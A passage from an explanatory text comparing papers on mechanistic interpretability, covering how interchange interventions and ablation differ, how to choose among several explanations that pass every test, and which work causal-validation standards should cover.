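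The two papers also differ on interchange interventions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* favours them over ablation because they can distinguish circuits that ablation cannot. In the network with two copies, setting A to 1 when the input is 0 makes the output 1, while a circuit containing only B predicts 0. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* objects that the usual accuracy score for these interventions does not directly compare internal values. A study can address both concerns by reporting interchange interventions and checking the internal values directly.

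A deeper disagreement is over what to do when several explanations pass every test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would prefer the one with the most virtues, because they take virtues to indicate truth. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts simplicity as a way to narrow the choice, but would report every explanation that remains. Its network with two copies supports reporting them all, because A and B are interchangeable and a general preference for simplicity gives no reason to pick one over the other. It would also be a mistake to choose an explanation that is simpler only because it leaves out a backup.

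Authors disagree about which work these standards should cover. Lin and Liu's rule lets researchers avoid the requirements by describing their findings without causal language, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work that generates hypotheses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation as mechanistic interpretability only if it is causal and falsifiable.
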